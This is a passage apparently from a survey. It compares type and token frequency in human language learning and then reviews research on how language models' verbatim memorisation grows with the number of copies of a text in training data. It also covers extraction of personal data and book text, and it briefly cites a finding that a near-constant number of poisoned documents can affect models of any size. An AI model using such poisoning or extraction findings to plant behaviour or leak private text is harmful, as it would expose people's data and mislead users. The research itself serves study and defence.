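The token frequency of the outer pairs was therefore the same for everyone, and only the number of different middle words changed. Accuracy again rose as that number increased from 2 to 24, though more gradually than in Gómez's experiment. But the students who heard a single middle word scored near 100%, about as well as those who heard 24 and significantly better than those who heard two. When another 60 students read the strings on a screen, the number of middle words made no significant difference.

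The near-perfect scores could have come from rote memory, since those students had heard only three strings, 144 times each. Onnis, Monaghan and colleagues (2004), in *Variability is the spice of learning*, tested this with 36 students and sets of 1, 2 and 24 middle words. This time, half the test strings contained a middle word the students had never heard. The students did well after hearing either one middle word or 24, and poorly after hearing two. So students who had heard a few strings many times could apply what they had learned to new strings.

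Onnis and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between the outer and middle words. With 24 middle words, the outer pairs stand out because they stay the same while the middle keeps changing. With one middle word, the outer pairs stand out because they change while the middle stays the same. With two, neither part stands out. If they are right, a little variety can make the pattern harder to learn than no variety. However, each condition had only 12 students, who learned a handful of words and knew by the time of the test that the strings followed rules.

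### The tolerance principle

Bybee's hypothesis does not specify how many types a pattern needs. The linguist Charles Yang proposed an exact answer in *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (2016). Under his tolerance principle, a rule that could apply to N items is productive only if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. The limit is 21 exceptions for 100 items.

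Yang derives the formula from the time it takes to find a word. He assumes that a speaker who has a rule first searches a list of exceptions, from most to least frequent, and applies the rule only after reaching the end. For every regular verb, the speaker therefore makes e checks before applying it. A speaker without a rule searches a single list of all N verbs, also ordered by frequency. By Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. The average search through the full list then takes roughly N / ln N steps. For 100 verbs, the average is 19.3 steps. A rule with 21 exceptions lowers it to 17.8, but a rule with 30 exceptions raises it to 23.3, so the speaker would find words faster without the rule.

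| Items the rule could cover | Exceptions allowed | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 21 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 144 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1,085 | 11% |

A rule can have a larger share of exceptions when the learner's vocabulary is small, which could help explain how young children form rules from little evidence. Once the learner knows a verb, hearing it more often does not change the count.

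Schuler, Yang and Newport tested the threshold in 2016 by teaching children and adults nine invented nouns, for which the limit is four exceptions. Children who learned five regular nouns and four exceptions used the regular ending on new nouns, but those who learned three regular nouns and six exceptions did not. Adults' results differed less between the two conditions, so the principle may describe children better.

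A sharp threshold is also hard to reconcile with other findings. According to Kapatsinski, the likelihood that people extend a pattern generally rises in proportion to its type frequency among similar words. Yang's derivation also assumes that people search through words one at a time, whereas in most models of word recognition many words become active at once.

It also assumes that people produce regular forms only by applying the rule, although they seem to store some of them as well. *Lexical storage and regular processes* (Booij, 1999) cites Dutch plurals such as "dagen" ("days") as evidence. These plurals kept a long vowel after the sound rule that had produced it disappeared, which could happen only if speakers had stored them while they were still regular.

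In German, whether the past participle ending -t passes the tolerance principle depends on how researchers count verbs. German verbs form the past participle with either -t or -en. Clahsen and Rothweiler counted verbs with separable prefixes as different verbs, as if "break up" and "break down" were separate entries in English, and found the two endings about equally common. Bybee counted each base verb once and found that 150 of 1,258 verbs take -en. The tolerance principle allows 176 exceptions for 1,258 verbs, so -t passes on Bybee's count. It fails by a wide margin on Clahsen and Rothweiler's count, where about half the verbs are exceptions.

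The German plural in -s is a harder case. Only 1% of the 200 most frequent nouns take it, yet speakers use it for about half of recent loanwords. Yang and Bybee both answer that the relevant group is nouns ending in a full vowel, such as "Auto", most of which take -s. This is reasonable, but the formula becomes harder to refute if researchers can choose the group after seeing the result.

### Exemplar theory

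Ben Ambridge rejects the assumption that people store rules at all. In *Against stored abstractions* (2020), he argued that speakers remember the utterances they hear and store no general patterns alongside them. When they need a form they have never heard, they work it out on the spot by comparison with the remembered cases, or exemplars, giving more weight to the most similar ones. In a simple version, the support for a pattern is

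support = number of exemplars × their average similarity to the new case

A speaker might know ten verbs like "string" and "fling", each with a similarity of 0.8 to the invented verb "spling", and 1,000 verbs with -ed whose average similarity to it is 0.005. The support would then be 8 for "splung" and 5 for "splinged". For an invented verb that sounds nothing like "string", the same memories would give -ed more support.

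This account explains knowledge of particular words and general patterns with a single store of memories, and the learner doesn't have to decide in advance which features will matter. However, Prasada and Pinker found that with invented verbs, resemblance to existing verbs affected people's use of irregular patterns but not their use of -ed, which looks like evidence for a stored rule. Bybee replies that English has so many -ed verbs, of so many kinds, that the pattern could be equally available for any new verb without a separate rule.

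Repetition is a problem for exemplar models that count every remembered utterance. If they were right, common irregular verbs such as "went" and "said" should strongly influence how people inflect new verbs, but people rarely copy them. Kapatsinski notes that counting every occurrence usually makes predictions of productivity worse. Bybee prefers a milder exemplar model, in which an identical repetition strengthens an existing exemplar instead of adding a new one. The number of exemplars then matches the number of types again, but the learner has to treat utterances that differ in voice and setting as the same word, which is already a modest abstraction.

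Highly general patterns are difficult for a different reason. "She gave him a book" and "They told me a story" follow the same pattern but share only the word "a", so it is unclear what would make them similar without a more abstract description. Ambridge partly conceded this point in *Abstractions made of exemplars* (2020), a reply to his critics. He now holds that people store exemplars and also represent them at several levels of abstraction. The remaining disagreement is about how closely general knowledge stays tied to the cases it came from.

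### Are types and tokens really different?

All these accounts need a way to decide whether two examples are different types. "Stand" and "understand" are different verbs, but anyone who knows "stood" can predict "understood", so the second verb adds no evidence about how a new verb would behave. Kapatsinski therefore treats an example as a new type only if the learner could not already be sure it would follow the pattern. The count depends on the task. "Stand" and "understand" count as one type for someone learning past tenses, but as two for someone learning to recognise "stand" inside longer words.

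The same reasoning applies to near-duplicates, such as the stock-market notices that differ only in company, date and price. A learner who knows the standard wording learns almost nothing more about it from another notice, but may learn something new about a company.

Type frequency may also be a proxy for something else, such as how varied the examples are. In an experiment on word recognition, Jones, Johns and Recchia varied the number of occurrences and the variety of contexts separately. People found words harder to recognise when they had occurred in very similar documents than in a wide range of documents. Counting the documents a word appears in would not capture this difference.

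Schmid (2018) argues further, in *Unifying entrenched tokens and schematized types as routinized commonalities of linguistic experience*, that the two kinds of repetition differ only in degree. Even the word "runs" is never exactly the same twice, because the voice, the surrounding words and the situation change, so a learner has to ignore some differences to recognise it. Recognising the pattern shared by "unhappy" and "unfair" means ignoring more differences, and recognising the pattern in sentences that share only their grammar means ignoring more still.

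In Schmid's account, a single process strengthens whatever successive experiences have in common. If someone keeps hearing "give me a break", the common part is the whole phrase. If they also hear "give me a kiss" and "give me a smile", the common part is "give me a" followed by a noun. Variable patterns take longer to learn because the common part is harder to detect.

Schmid accepts that the evidence supports a practical distinction between the two kinds of repetition. He claims only that one mechanism can produce both effects, and he illustrates this with existing data on phrases such as "go unnoticed" rather than a new experiment. The idea is still testable, because near-duplicates should have effects between those of exact copies and very different examples.

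### Predictions for any learner

None of these accounts depends on the learner being human, so researchers can test them on language models too. A fair test keeps the total number of exposures fixed, as Onnis and colleagues did, because otherwise a learner who gets more variants also gets more practice. It also measures recall of the old examples separately from performance on new ones.

The accounts disagree most clearly about what happens when a learner hears "strung" 1,000 more times. If each hearing counts as a separate exemplar, the learner should become more likely to say "splung". Under the tolerance principle, nothing should change. Bybee would expect "strung" itself to become stronger while its pattern gains little support or even loses some.

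| Account | Many copies of one example | Many variants | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybee's hypothesis | Better recall of the example, with little or no wider use of its pattern | Wider use of the pattern in new cases | Extra copies extend the pattern as much as the same number of new variants |
| Tolerance principle | No effect on the rule once the learner knows the example | General use of the rule, but only once exceptions are within N / ln N | Use of the rule grows smoothly past the threshold, or changes when only the copy count does |
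| Exemplar theory, counting every occurrence | Similar new cases follow the copied example more often | New cases follow the variants they most resemble | Copies have no effect on similar new cases |
| Schmid's single process | Fast learning of a fixed string | Slower learning of whatever the variants share | The effects change abruptly between exact copies and near-duplicates |
| Contrast between fixed and changing parts | Possible learning of the pattern, if a few repeated strings differ in the right place | Good learning with many variants, poor learning with only a few | Learning improves steadily from one variant to many |

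## How does a language model's verbatim recall grow with the number of copies?

The more often a text occurs in the training data, the more likely a language model is to recite it. Researchers have confirmed this repeatedly since 2021, but their curves differ in shape, partly because they test recall in different ways. A single copy usually changes a model's predictions slightly without making the text recoverable. When a model recites a text that seems to occur only once, the text is often easy to guess, or the corpus contains close variants of it.

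### The first measurements

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found far more repetition in standard corpora than their creators had intended. One 61-word passage of wedding advice occurred 61,036 times in C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, even though C4's creators had removed repeated paragraphs.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, one with repeated strings of 50 tokens or more removed and the other with near-duplicate documents removed. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one epoch, 1.93% of the tokens from the model trained on the original C4 were in stretches of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The figure was 0.14% for the model trained without the repeated strings and 0.19% for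 the one trained without the near-duplicate documents. Both predicted new text at least as well as the model trained on the original C4.

This comparison showed that repetition matters, but not how much each extra copy adds. Two papers from early 2022 measured that. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models write freely and counted how often each 100-character string from the training data appeared in the output. A string with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one, whereas a model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would have written it only ten times as often. The disproportion appeared in every model they tested, with longer and shorter strings and with several sampling methods.

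Kandpal and colleagues left the disproportion unexplained. Part of the reason may be that the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small improvements multiply. If repetition raises the probability of each token in a 25-token string from 0.50 to 0.66, the probability of the whole string rises by a factor of

(0.66 / 0.50)²⁵ ≈ 1,030

Carlini and colleagues took strings from the models' training data and gave the models the opening of each string. The share that a model continued exactly rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Most strings in a corpus are rare, so a random sample would have contained very few with many copies. The researchers therefore divided copy counts from 2 to 900 into narrow ranges and drew 1,000 strings of each length they tested from each range.

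To see how much of this was guesswork, they gave the same openings to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the strings, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on the strings completed 40%.

### What a log-linear curve says

A straight line on a logarithmic scale has the form

share recalled = a + b × log₁₀(copies)

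Each tenfold increase in copies adds the same number of percentage points, b, to the verbatim recall rate. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore raises recall as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as many extra copies.

The formula can hold only over a middle range of copy counts, because outside that range it gives recall rates below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a model recalls 20% of strings with 10 copies and 50% of strings with 100. The formula then gives 80% for 1,000 copies, but 110% for 10,000 and −10% for a single copy. Carlini and colleagues also found strings with thousands of copies that their largest model still failed to reproduce exactly, often because it got a few unimportant characters wrong.

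Average recall across a corpus can also rise steadily even if a few extra copies take the model from failing to succeeding on each text. Some strings may need ten copies before a model can recite them, and others 10,000. If these thresholds are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, the share of strings recalled will rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of copies. The average curve is then a poor guide to how one more copy will affect recall of a particular text.

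The difficulty of the strings can matter more than their number of copies. T5 models, which learn by filling in deleted words, recalled strings with 138 to 158 copies more easily than strings with 159 to 196. The strings in the first group consisted mainly of blank space.

### Experiments that set the copy count

Texts that people copy often, such as software licences and Bible verses, differ in other ways too from texts that they copy rarely. An experimenter can remove these differences by choosing the texts first and then deciding how often each will appear.

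Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, varied the number of copies in fine-tuning data. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with the text before it, to 75,000 ordinary training examples. Each address or number had 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 copies. Training ran for three epochs, so a model was trained on an item with 50 copies 150 times. The researchers then prompted the model with the preceding text and checked whether the address or number appeared in its answer.

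Recall differed widely among the four models, which had 1 to 2 billion parameters. Gemma-2-2B produced 47% of the items at five copies and 88% at ten. LLaMA-3.2-1B produced 16% at five and 64% at ten. Gemma-3-1B produced almost none at ten copies, 8% at 20 and 62% at 50. VaultGemma-1B, which was pretrained with a privacy-protecting method, produced only 46% at 50 copies.

These figures compare different items at each copy count. In a further experiment, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B repeatedly on the same 50 items and changed only the number of copies:

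| Copies of each item | Share of items the model produced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

Recall followed an S-shape, which the formula leaves out. It rose by 54 percentage points when the number of copies doubled from five to ten, but by only five points when it doubled again to 20. The 50 items were all of a similar kind, so the steep rise is also consistent with the idea that the straight line in natural corpora comes from mixing easy and hard strings.

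The training method can change how recall grows with the number of copies. Gradient clipping, which limits how far any one example can shift the parameters, kept LLaMA-3.2-1B's recall near zero at ten copies, but the model still reproduced every item at 50. In Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised recall at 50 copies from 62% to 83%. Differentially private training, which adds random noise as well as clipping, kept all four models from reproducing any item, even at 50 copies. However, LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%. Carlini and colleagues had warned that differential privacy protects individual examples and does not prevent memorisation of highly duplicated text, so models trained this way might still recall text repeated many more times.

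Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) built a pretraining corpus of about 103 billion tokens for *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, with 5% of it from Project Gutenberg's collection of old books. They sorted book excerpts of 4,096 tokens into 12 groups, which appeared between 1 and 128 times. Beforehand, they used a model trained only on web text to discard duplicates and excerpts that it already seemed to have memorised, and to make the groups equally predictable.

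They trained two models of 3 billion parameters on this material. The first learned to predict each text from left to right. The second learned to fill in the middle, a method often used for models that write code. The training software cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle section to the end, so the model sees the text on both sides of the gap before predicting what is missing. Each repetition of an excerpt used different cuts, so the second model saw up to 128 rearrangements of the same words instead of the 128 identical copies the first model saw.

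Both models then received 100 tokens from a book and had to continue with the next 32. The left-to-right model's recall rose quickly at first and then more slowly, much as Carlini and colleagues had found. The fill-in-the-middle model's recall was low after a few repetitions but rose roughly linearly with the number of repetitions, and at 128 it was slightly higher than the left-to-right model's. Overall, the left-to-right model reproduced 3,279 passages and the fill-in-the-middle model 2,230, each about 1% or less of the passages tested.

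Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that identical copies concentrate probability on one exact continuation, while the rearrangements spread it over many partial reconstructions. On average, the second model's output overlapped only slightly more with the original (0.198 against 0.190 on a scale from 0 to 1). The experiment stops at 128 repetitions, so it does not show whether the straight line continues.

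### How the test changes the curve

A test that demands a long exact match will show recall beginning at a higher copy count than a more lenient test. Von Arx and Dieudonné counted a passage as recoverable if the model gave the whole continuation a probability of at least 0.1%. That sounds lenient, but for 32 tokens it requires an average probability per token of

0.001^(1/32) = 0.806

For 50 tokens, the average token probability has to be 0.871. One unlikely token can make a passage fail. When the passage length was varied from 20 to 50 tokens, the fill-in-the-middle model needed more repetitions to overtake the other model on the longer passages. Which of the two models recalls more can therefore depend on the length of the passages tested.

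Measured recall also depends on which outputs count as correct, because a common opening may have several continuations in the training data. For strings with 100 copies, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the corpus.

Tests based on loss detect memorisation after far fewer copies, because they measure whether a text has become more predictable without requiring the model to write it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted artificial 100-token sequences into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then tried to distinguish these sequences from similar ones the model had never seen, by comparing its loss on each sequence with another model's loss. Given one sequence of each kind, their method would pick the one the model had seen 59% of the time after one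 copy and 90% of the time after ten, compared with 50% for guessing.

A single exposure can thus leave a measurable trace in a model, as Gurevich, Johnson and Goldberg argued it must in people. But the trace may be too weak to detect. When Kandpal and colleagues applied similar tests to strings that a model had generated, the tests did little better than chance on strings with one copy in the training data.

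A detectable trace of a text is also a poor guide to whether a model will recite it. Noor and colleagues tested whether loss could predict which addresses and numbers from the training data a model would produce. Given one item the model produced and one it did not, loss correctly distinguished them 69% of the time. A newer method, which was very good at recognising training data in a related set of tests, was right only 54% of the time.

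Repeated sampling should, in principle, find some texts that greedy decoding misses. Noor and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and obtained much the same curves, apart from a few isolated successes at one or two copies. But ten samples give an even chance of finding an item only if each has about a 7% chance of success, so drawing more samples could uncover items with fewer copies.

### Can a model memorise a text after one exposure?

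Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, began with passages that a 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite, and counted how often each occurred in its training data. About 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They read through the remaining 6%, which looked like cases of memorisation from very few copies, and found four explanations:

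| Type of passage | Share | How the model could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The wording is standard, and the prompt usually supplies the details that vary |
| Variation | 21% | The passage differs from other texts in spacing, punctuation or a few words |
| Regular sequence | 17% | The passage continues a pattern, such as a list of numbers |
| Combination | 8% | The prompt shows how to combine several common patterns |

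In some of these cases, a version of the model saved before training reached the passage could already write it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* also warns against relying on matching strings to decide whether a text was in the training data.

Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures directly. They inserted a new passage once into the training data of partly trained models and continued training for 200 steps. With 128 examples in each training step, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at most about 12 tokens of the passage, and only about five if its tokens were in random order. Recall fell as the number of examples per step rose, and the original pretraining had used 1,024. They concluded that models smaller than this one are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one exposure. The experiment does not rule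 this out for today's much larger models.

Even real recitation depends partly on general knowledge of language. Huang and colleagues compared two models trained on almost the same data, except that only the first model's data included the test passages. The second model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the first could recite. For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal states from the first model into the second. This could make the second model produce the next token or two, but almost never the next four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second model used its own version of that layer, which it had learned from other text.

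A model therefore seems to store some parts of a passage and fill in the rest as it would with any other text. This may explain why the models generally memorised ordinary passages more easily than shuffled ones, although shuffled passages are more distinctive. A model that recites a 50-token passage has also not necessarily stored each token separately.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorted all the 64-token passages that a family of models could reproduce, when prompted with the first half, into three categories. Recitation covers text with at least six copies, such as licences, liturgy and web page boilerplate. Reconstruction covers text that repeats a short sequence or counts upwards. Recollection covers the remaining text, which has few copies and no obvious pattern.

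They chose six copies as the boundary because predictability mattered much less above it. Among texts with fewer copies, the ones the model memorised were much more predictable than the ones it did not, but this difference almost disappeared among texts with many copies. Enough repetition can apparently make up for unpredictable wording.

Recitation accounted for most of the memorised text in every model, but recollection's share rose from 4.5% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.3% in the largest (12 billion). This could mean that large models can memorise some texts from very few exposures. However, Prashanth and colleagues defined reconstruction narrowly, so many of the templates that Huang and colleagues described would count as recollection. Much of the recollected text was also legal or religious, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the small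 differences between versions of a familiar text.

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues for studying how models develop during training. It concludes that true verbatim memorisation requires repetition and that apparent exceptions are often reconstructions. It also notes that nobody can yet reliably predict, without training a large model, which particular sequences it will memorise.

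### How much does a near-duplicate count?

All these copy counts depend on what counts as a copy. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a near-duplicate contributes to memorisation of the original. They first recorded how detectable a 100-token sequence became as they added exact copies. They then replaced the copies with altered versions and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. Dividing by the number of altered versions gives a value ρ for each one, where 1 means as good as an exact copy and 0 means no effect. If the contributions simply add up, then

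effective copies = exact copies + sum of the ρ values of the near-duplicates

With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 in the models with reported figures, and with half replaced it was still 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens lowered ρ only to 0.83, whereas scattering the same 20-token pieces through the training data lowered it to 0.48. The models had evidently learned to connect the pieces across the inserted tokens.

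These results agree with Schmid's idea that exact and varied repetition differ only in degree, since ρ fell gradually as the texts became less alike. But the benefit came mostly from shared wording, and shared meaning added little. Altered copies helped recall only slightly more when the replacement tokens fitted the context than when they were random, and paraphrases helped mainly through the tokens they shared. A thousand paraphrases of the sentence about the brass rod would therefore do little to help a model recite one of them, except where they use the same words.

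Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, behave increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. They ask whether such documents still teach a model anything new, whereas Shilov and colleagues measured small models' memory for particular wording, so both findings may be correct.

Near-duplicates are common enough to distort the earlier measurements. In SlimPajama, a corpus whose creators had already removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies also had, on average, 3,000 near-duplicates that differed in about a tenth of their tokens. If each near-duplicate counts as 0.6 of a copy, the sequence effectively has 2,800 copies.

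The error in copy counts varies from string to string. If every count were too low by the same factor, the log-linear curve would shift sideways but keep its slope. In their earlier study, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the corpus Carlini and colleagues used had at least one near-duplicate with four or fewer tokens changed, and that 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. The problem is worst for rare texts. A string with one exact copy and ten near-duplicates, each with a tenth of its tokens changed, would have about seven effective copies, but an exact-match search would find only one.

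Deduplication can also miss near-copies. A program that removes repeated strings of 50 tokens will miss two 100-token passages if they differ in a few evenly spaced places. Carlini and colleagues tested the models that Lee, Ippolito and colleagues had trained. For strings with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, removing exact repeats cut recall from 3.6% to 1.2%. For strings with more than about 100 copies it made no difference, probably because the software had missed many of the near-copies.

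### Whole books

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested how much of a book commercial systems can reproduce. The study repeatedly asked a model to continue a book and compared the output with the original. It obtained long, nearly exact passages from books still in copyright. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced text from *The Hobbit*. In a passage from *The Catcher in the Rye*, a model wrote "kick" where the novel has "bang", but kept almost all of the surrounding words.

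A test that requires 50 identical tokens would reject any stretch containing that "kick", so it would understate how much of the book the model had retained. These results are also hard to place on a copy-count curve, because outsiders cannot count the copies in the training data of most commercial models. The count also varies within a book, because people quote its best-known passages in reviews, essays and collections of quotations. The training data may contain the opening line thousands of times, but a page from the middle only as often as the whole book.

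## Why is the same number of copies memorised by one model and not by another?

The models that Noor and colleagues tested recalled very different amounts at the same copy count. But they also differed in size, design and earlier training, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. To isolate one factor, researchers have to train models that differ only in that factor. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and found that recall depends on the size of the corpus, the size of the model and when in training the copies appear.

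### The Hubble suite

The suite has eight core models, with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. For each of these four combinations, Wei and colleagues trained a standard model on the web text alone and a perturbed model on the same text with extra passages inserted. They chose text that developers would not want a model to recite, such as excerpts from books, biographies, chat logs, and test questions with their answers.

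Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the copy count was unrelated to how easy a passage was to memorise. The passages with no copies served as controls. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the passages. The inserted copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

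One run contained many kinds of passage, which might have affected one another. Wei and colleagues therefore trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one group of passages (copyright, privacy or test questions). The results matched those of the model trained with all three groups.

### Corpus size and model size

At the same copy count, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion, on nearly every test. Diluting the copies with more training data therefore reduces memorisation, at least for scattered passages in ordinary web text. Of the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the larger one memorised more at each copy count, and its memorisation was measurable after fewer copies.

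Dilution did not prevent memorisation of passages with many copies. Wei and colleagues tested how well the larger model's loss separated passages it had seen from passages it had not. For excerpts from little-read books, in the 500-billion-token corpus, the results were:

| Copies of the seen passage | Chance of picking it out from a seen and an unseen passage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 16 | 73% |
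| 64 | 99.6% |
| 256 | 100% |

Guessing would give 50%. Shilov and colleagues reliably detected texts after fewer copies, but they fine-tuned a model on far less text and used a different test.

Wei and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how easily their 1-billion-parameter models memorised popular and obscure books, and only a slight difference in the larger models. They had expected popular books to be easier to memorise because other web pages are more likely to discuss them. Discussion of a book elsewhere in the corpus evidently did little to help a model recite a particular page.

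### How much of the text the prompt contains

Some of the inserted biographies described invented people, with details such as a birthplace, a university, an email address and a long random identification code. After 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied missing details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the biography. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the person's name.

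The difference is clearest for the identification code, which the model could generate when prompted with the rest of the biography but not with the name alone. Given only the name, it continued with a generic statement. It could often produce email addresses, however, from a short prompt. Some correct answers did not depend on memory, since even the standard models could sometimes predict a nationality from a name.

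The prompt probably matters so much because a model trained on one fixed biography links each detail to the preceding sentences and not to the name, as Allen-Zhu and Li found earlier. In line with this, a large Hubble model trained on paraphrased biographies did better when prompted with only the name than the one trained on exact copies. Two researchers using different prompts could test the same model on the same biography and reach opposite conclusions about whether it had memorised the person's university.

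### Forgetting during training

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the passages during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorisation of them. When they appeared in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one trained with the copies spread throughout.

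The first-quarter model had learned the passages and then forgotten them. Wei and colleagues tested versions of the models saved every 2,000 steps, using passages with 256 copies. Memorisation rose while the copies were appearing, peaked when they stopped, and then declined. The last-quarter model had less time to forget. By the time it saw the copies, the training schedule had reduced the learning rate to about a quarter of its maximum, so each copy changed the model's parameters less, but it still retained the passages.

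By ordinary measures, a model can completely forget sequences it was trained on. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), Nguyen, Norman and Reddy trained small models on random sequences of zeros and ones, then switched to a new set. By the end of training, the models had forgotten the original sequences.

Nguyen and colleagues combined parts of the model from before and after the switch to find where the memories had been. Language models of this type have attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each position. With the old feed-forward layers and the new attention layers, the model again predicted the original sequences better than chance, so the feed-forward layers had held at least part of the memory. But the old layers came from a saved copy, so the result does not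 show that the final model still contained the sequences.

Attention layers can store information too. In a 2024 sequel to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models without feed-forward layers. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, these models stored about as much as models with feed-forward layers, but after 100 exposures they stored less than two-thirds as much.

### Is relative frequency what counts?

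Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. If relative frequency were all that mattered, a model trained on 500 billion tokens with 80 copies of a text should recall it as well as a model trained on 100 billion tokens with 16 copies. Hubble does not include that comparison, because each of its copy counts is four times the previous one, while its larger corpus is five times the size of the smaller.

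The larger corpus also spaces the copies further apart, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Training took 48,000 steps on the smaller corpus and 238,500 on the larger, so a text with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 steps in the smaller corpus and once every 14,900 in the larger. The model trained on the larger corpus therefore had about five times as many steps between copies in which it could forget the text.

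The timing experiments show that relative frequency alone doesn't determine whether a model memorises a passage. The first-quarter and last-quarter models trained on the same number of copies in a corpus of the same size, but the first-quarter model forgot the passages and the last-quarter model recalled them best.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on biographies of invented people, with 100 exposures to each person. These target biographies made up one-eighth of the training tokens, and the rest was filler. When the filler described 100 million other people, the models stored one-twentieth as much about the target people as they did without filler. When it described only 1,000 people over and over, they stored as much as without filler. The target biographies had the same share of the training data and the same average spacing in both cases, so the difference must come from the filler.

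The constant stream of new details in the varied filler is more likely to have hindered memorisation by pulling the parameters in other directions than by simply using up the available space. Most of the people in the filler never appeared during a given run, and the models learned almost nothing about them. Repetitive filler stops shifting the parameters once the model has learned it. Developers who wanted to dilute a dangerous text would therefore gain little by adding repetitive material, even though it would lower the text's share of the corpus.

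Labels can also reduce the effect of filler on memorisation. Varied filler cut a model's capacity to store target biographies 20-fold, but only twofold when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every target biography. They suggest that a website's name at the top of its pages could have the same effect. If so, filler may interfere less with memorising text from a recognisable source than with memorising the same text scattered across the web.

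Results on model behaviour also count against a simple rule based on relative frequency. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents affected models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have partly offset the dilution.

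### How much can a model store?

A model with more parameters can memorise more. Researchers measure this capacity in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits.

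They then calculated how many bits the model's predictions saved when writing down the sequences, and took that saving as the amount the model had memorised. As they added more sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that the amount of factual knowledge a model stores depends on how often it encounters each fact. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and about 1 bit after 100. Most of these exposures used different wordings, so they repeated the content without copying a text.

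The number of people a model can remember follows from these figures. Each invented person has one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 main subjects and 263 employers. Leaving aside the name, one person's details contain

log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

A model with 100 million parameters can then hold about

- 100 million × 1 / 47.6 ≈ 2.1 million people after 100 exposures each
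- 100 million × 2 / 47.6 ≈ 4.2 million people after 1,000 exposures each

With only 100 exposures, a model would need about 200 million parameters to store the information about all 4.2 million people. Within this range, doubling the model's size makes up for a tenfold reduction in repetition.

A model's design matters most when exposures are few. Allen-Zhu and Li found that different designs stored nearly the same amount after 1,000 exposures. After 100, models based on the older GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as models built like Meta's LLaMA, mainly because LLaMA uses a type of feed-forward layer that takes longer to train. Compressing models after training to 8 bits per parameter had almost no effect on their capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it by more than half.

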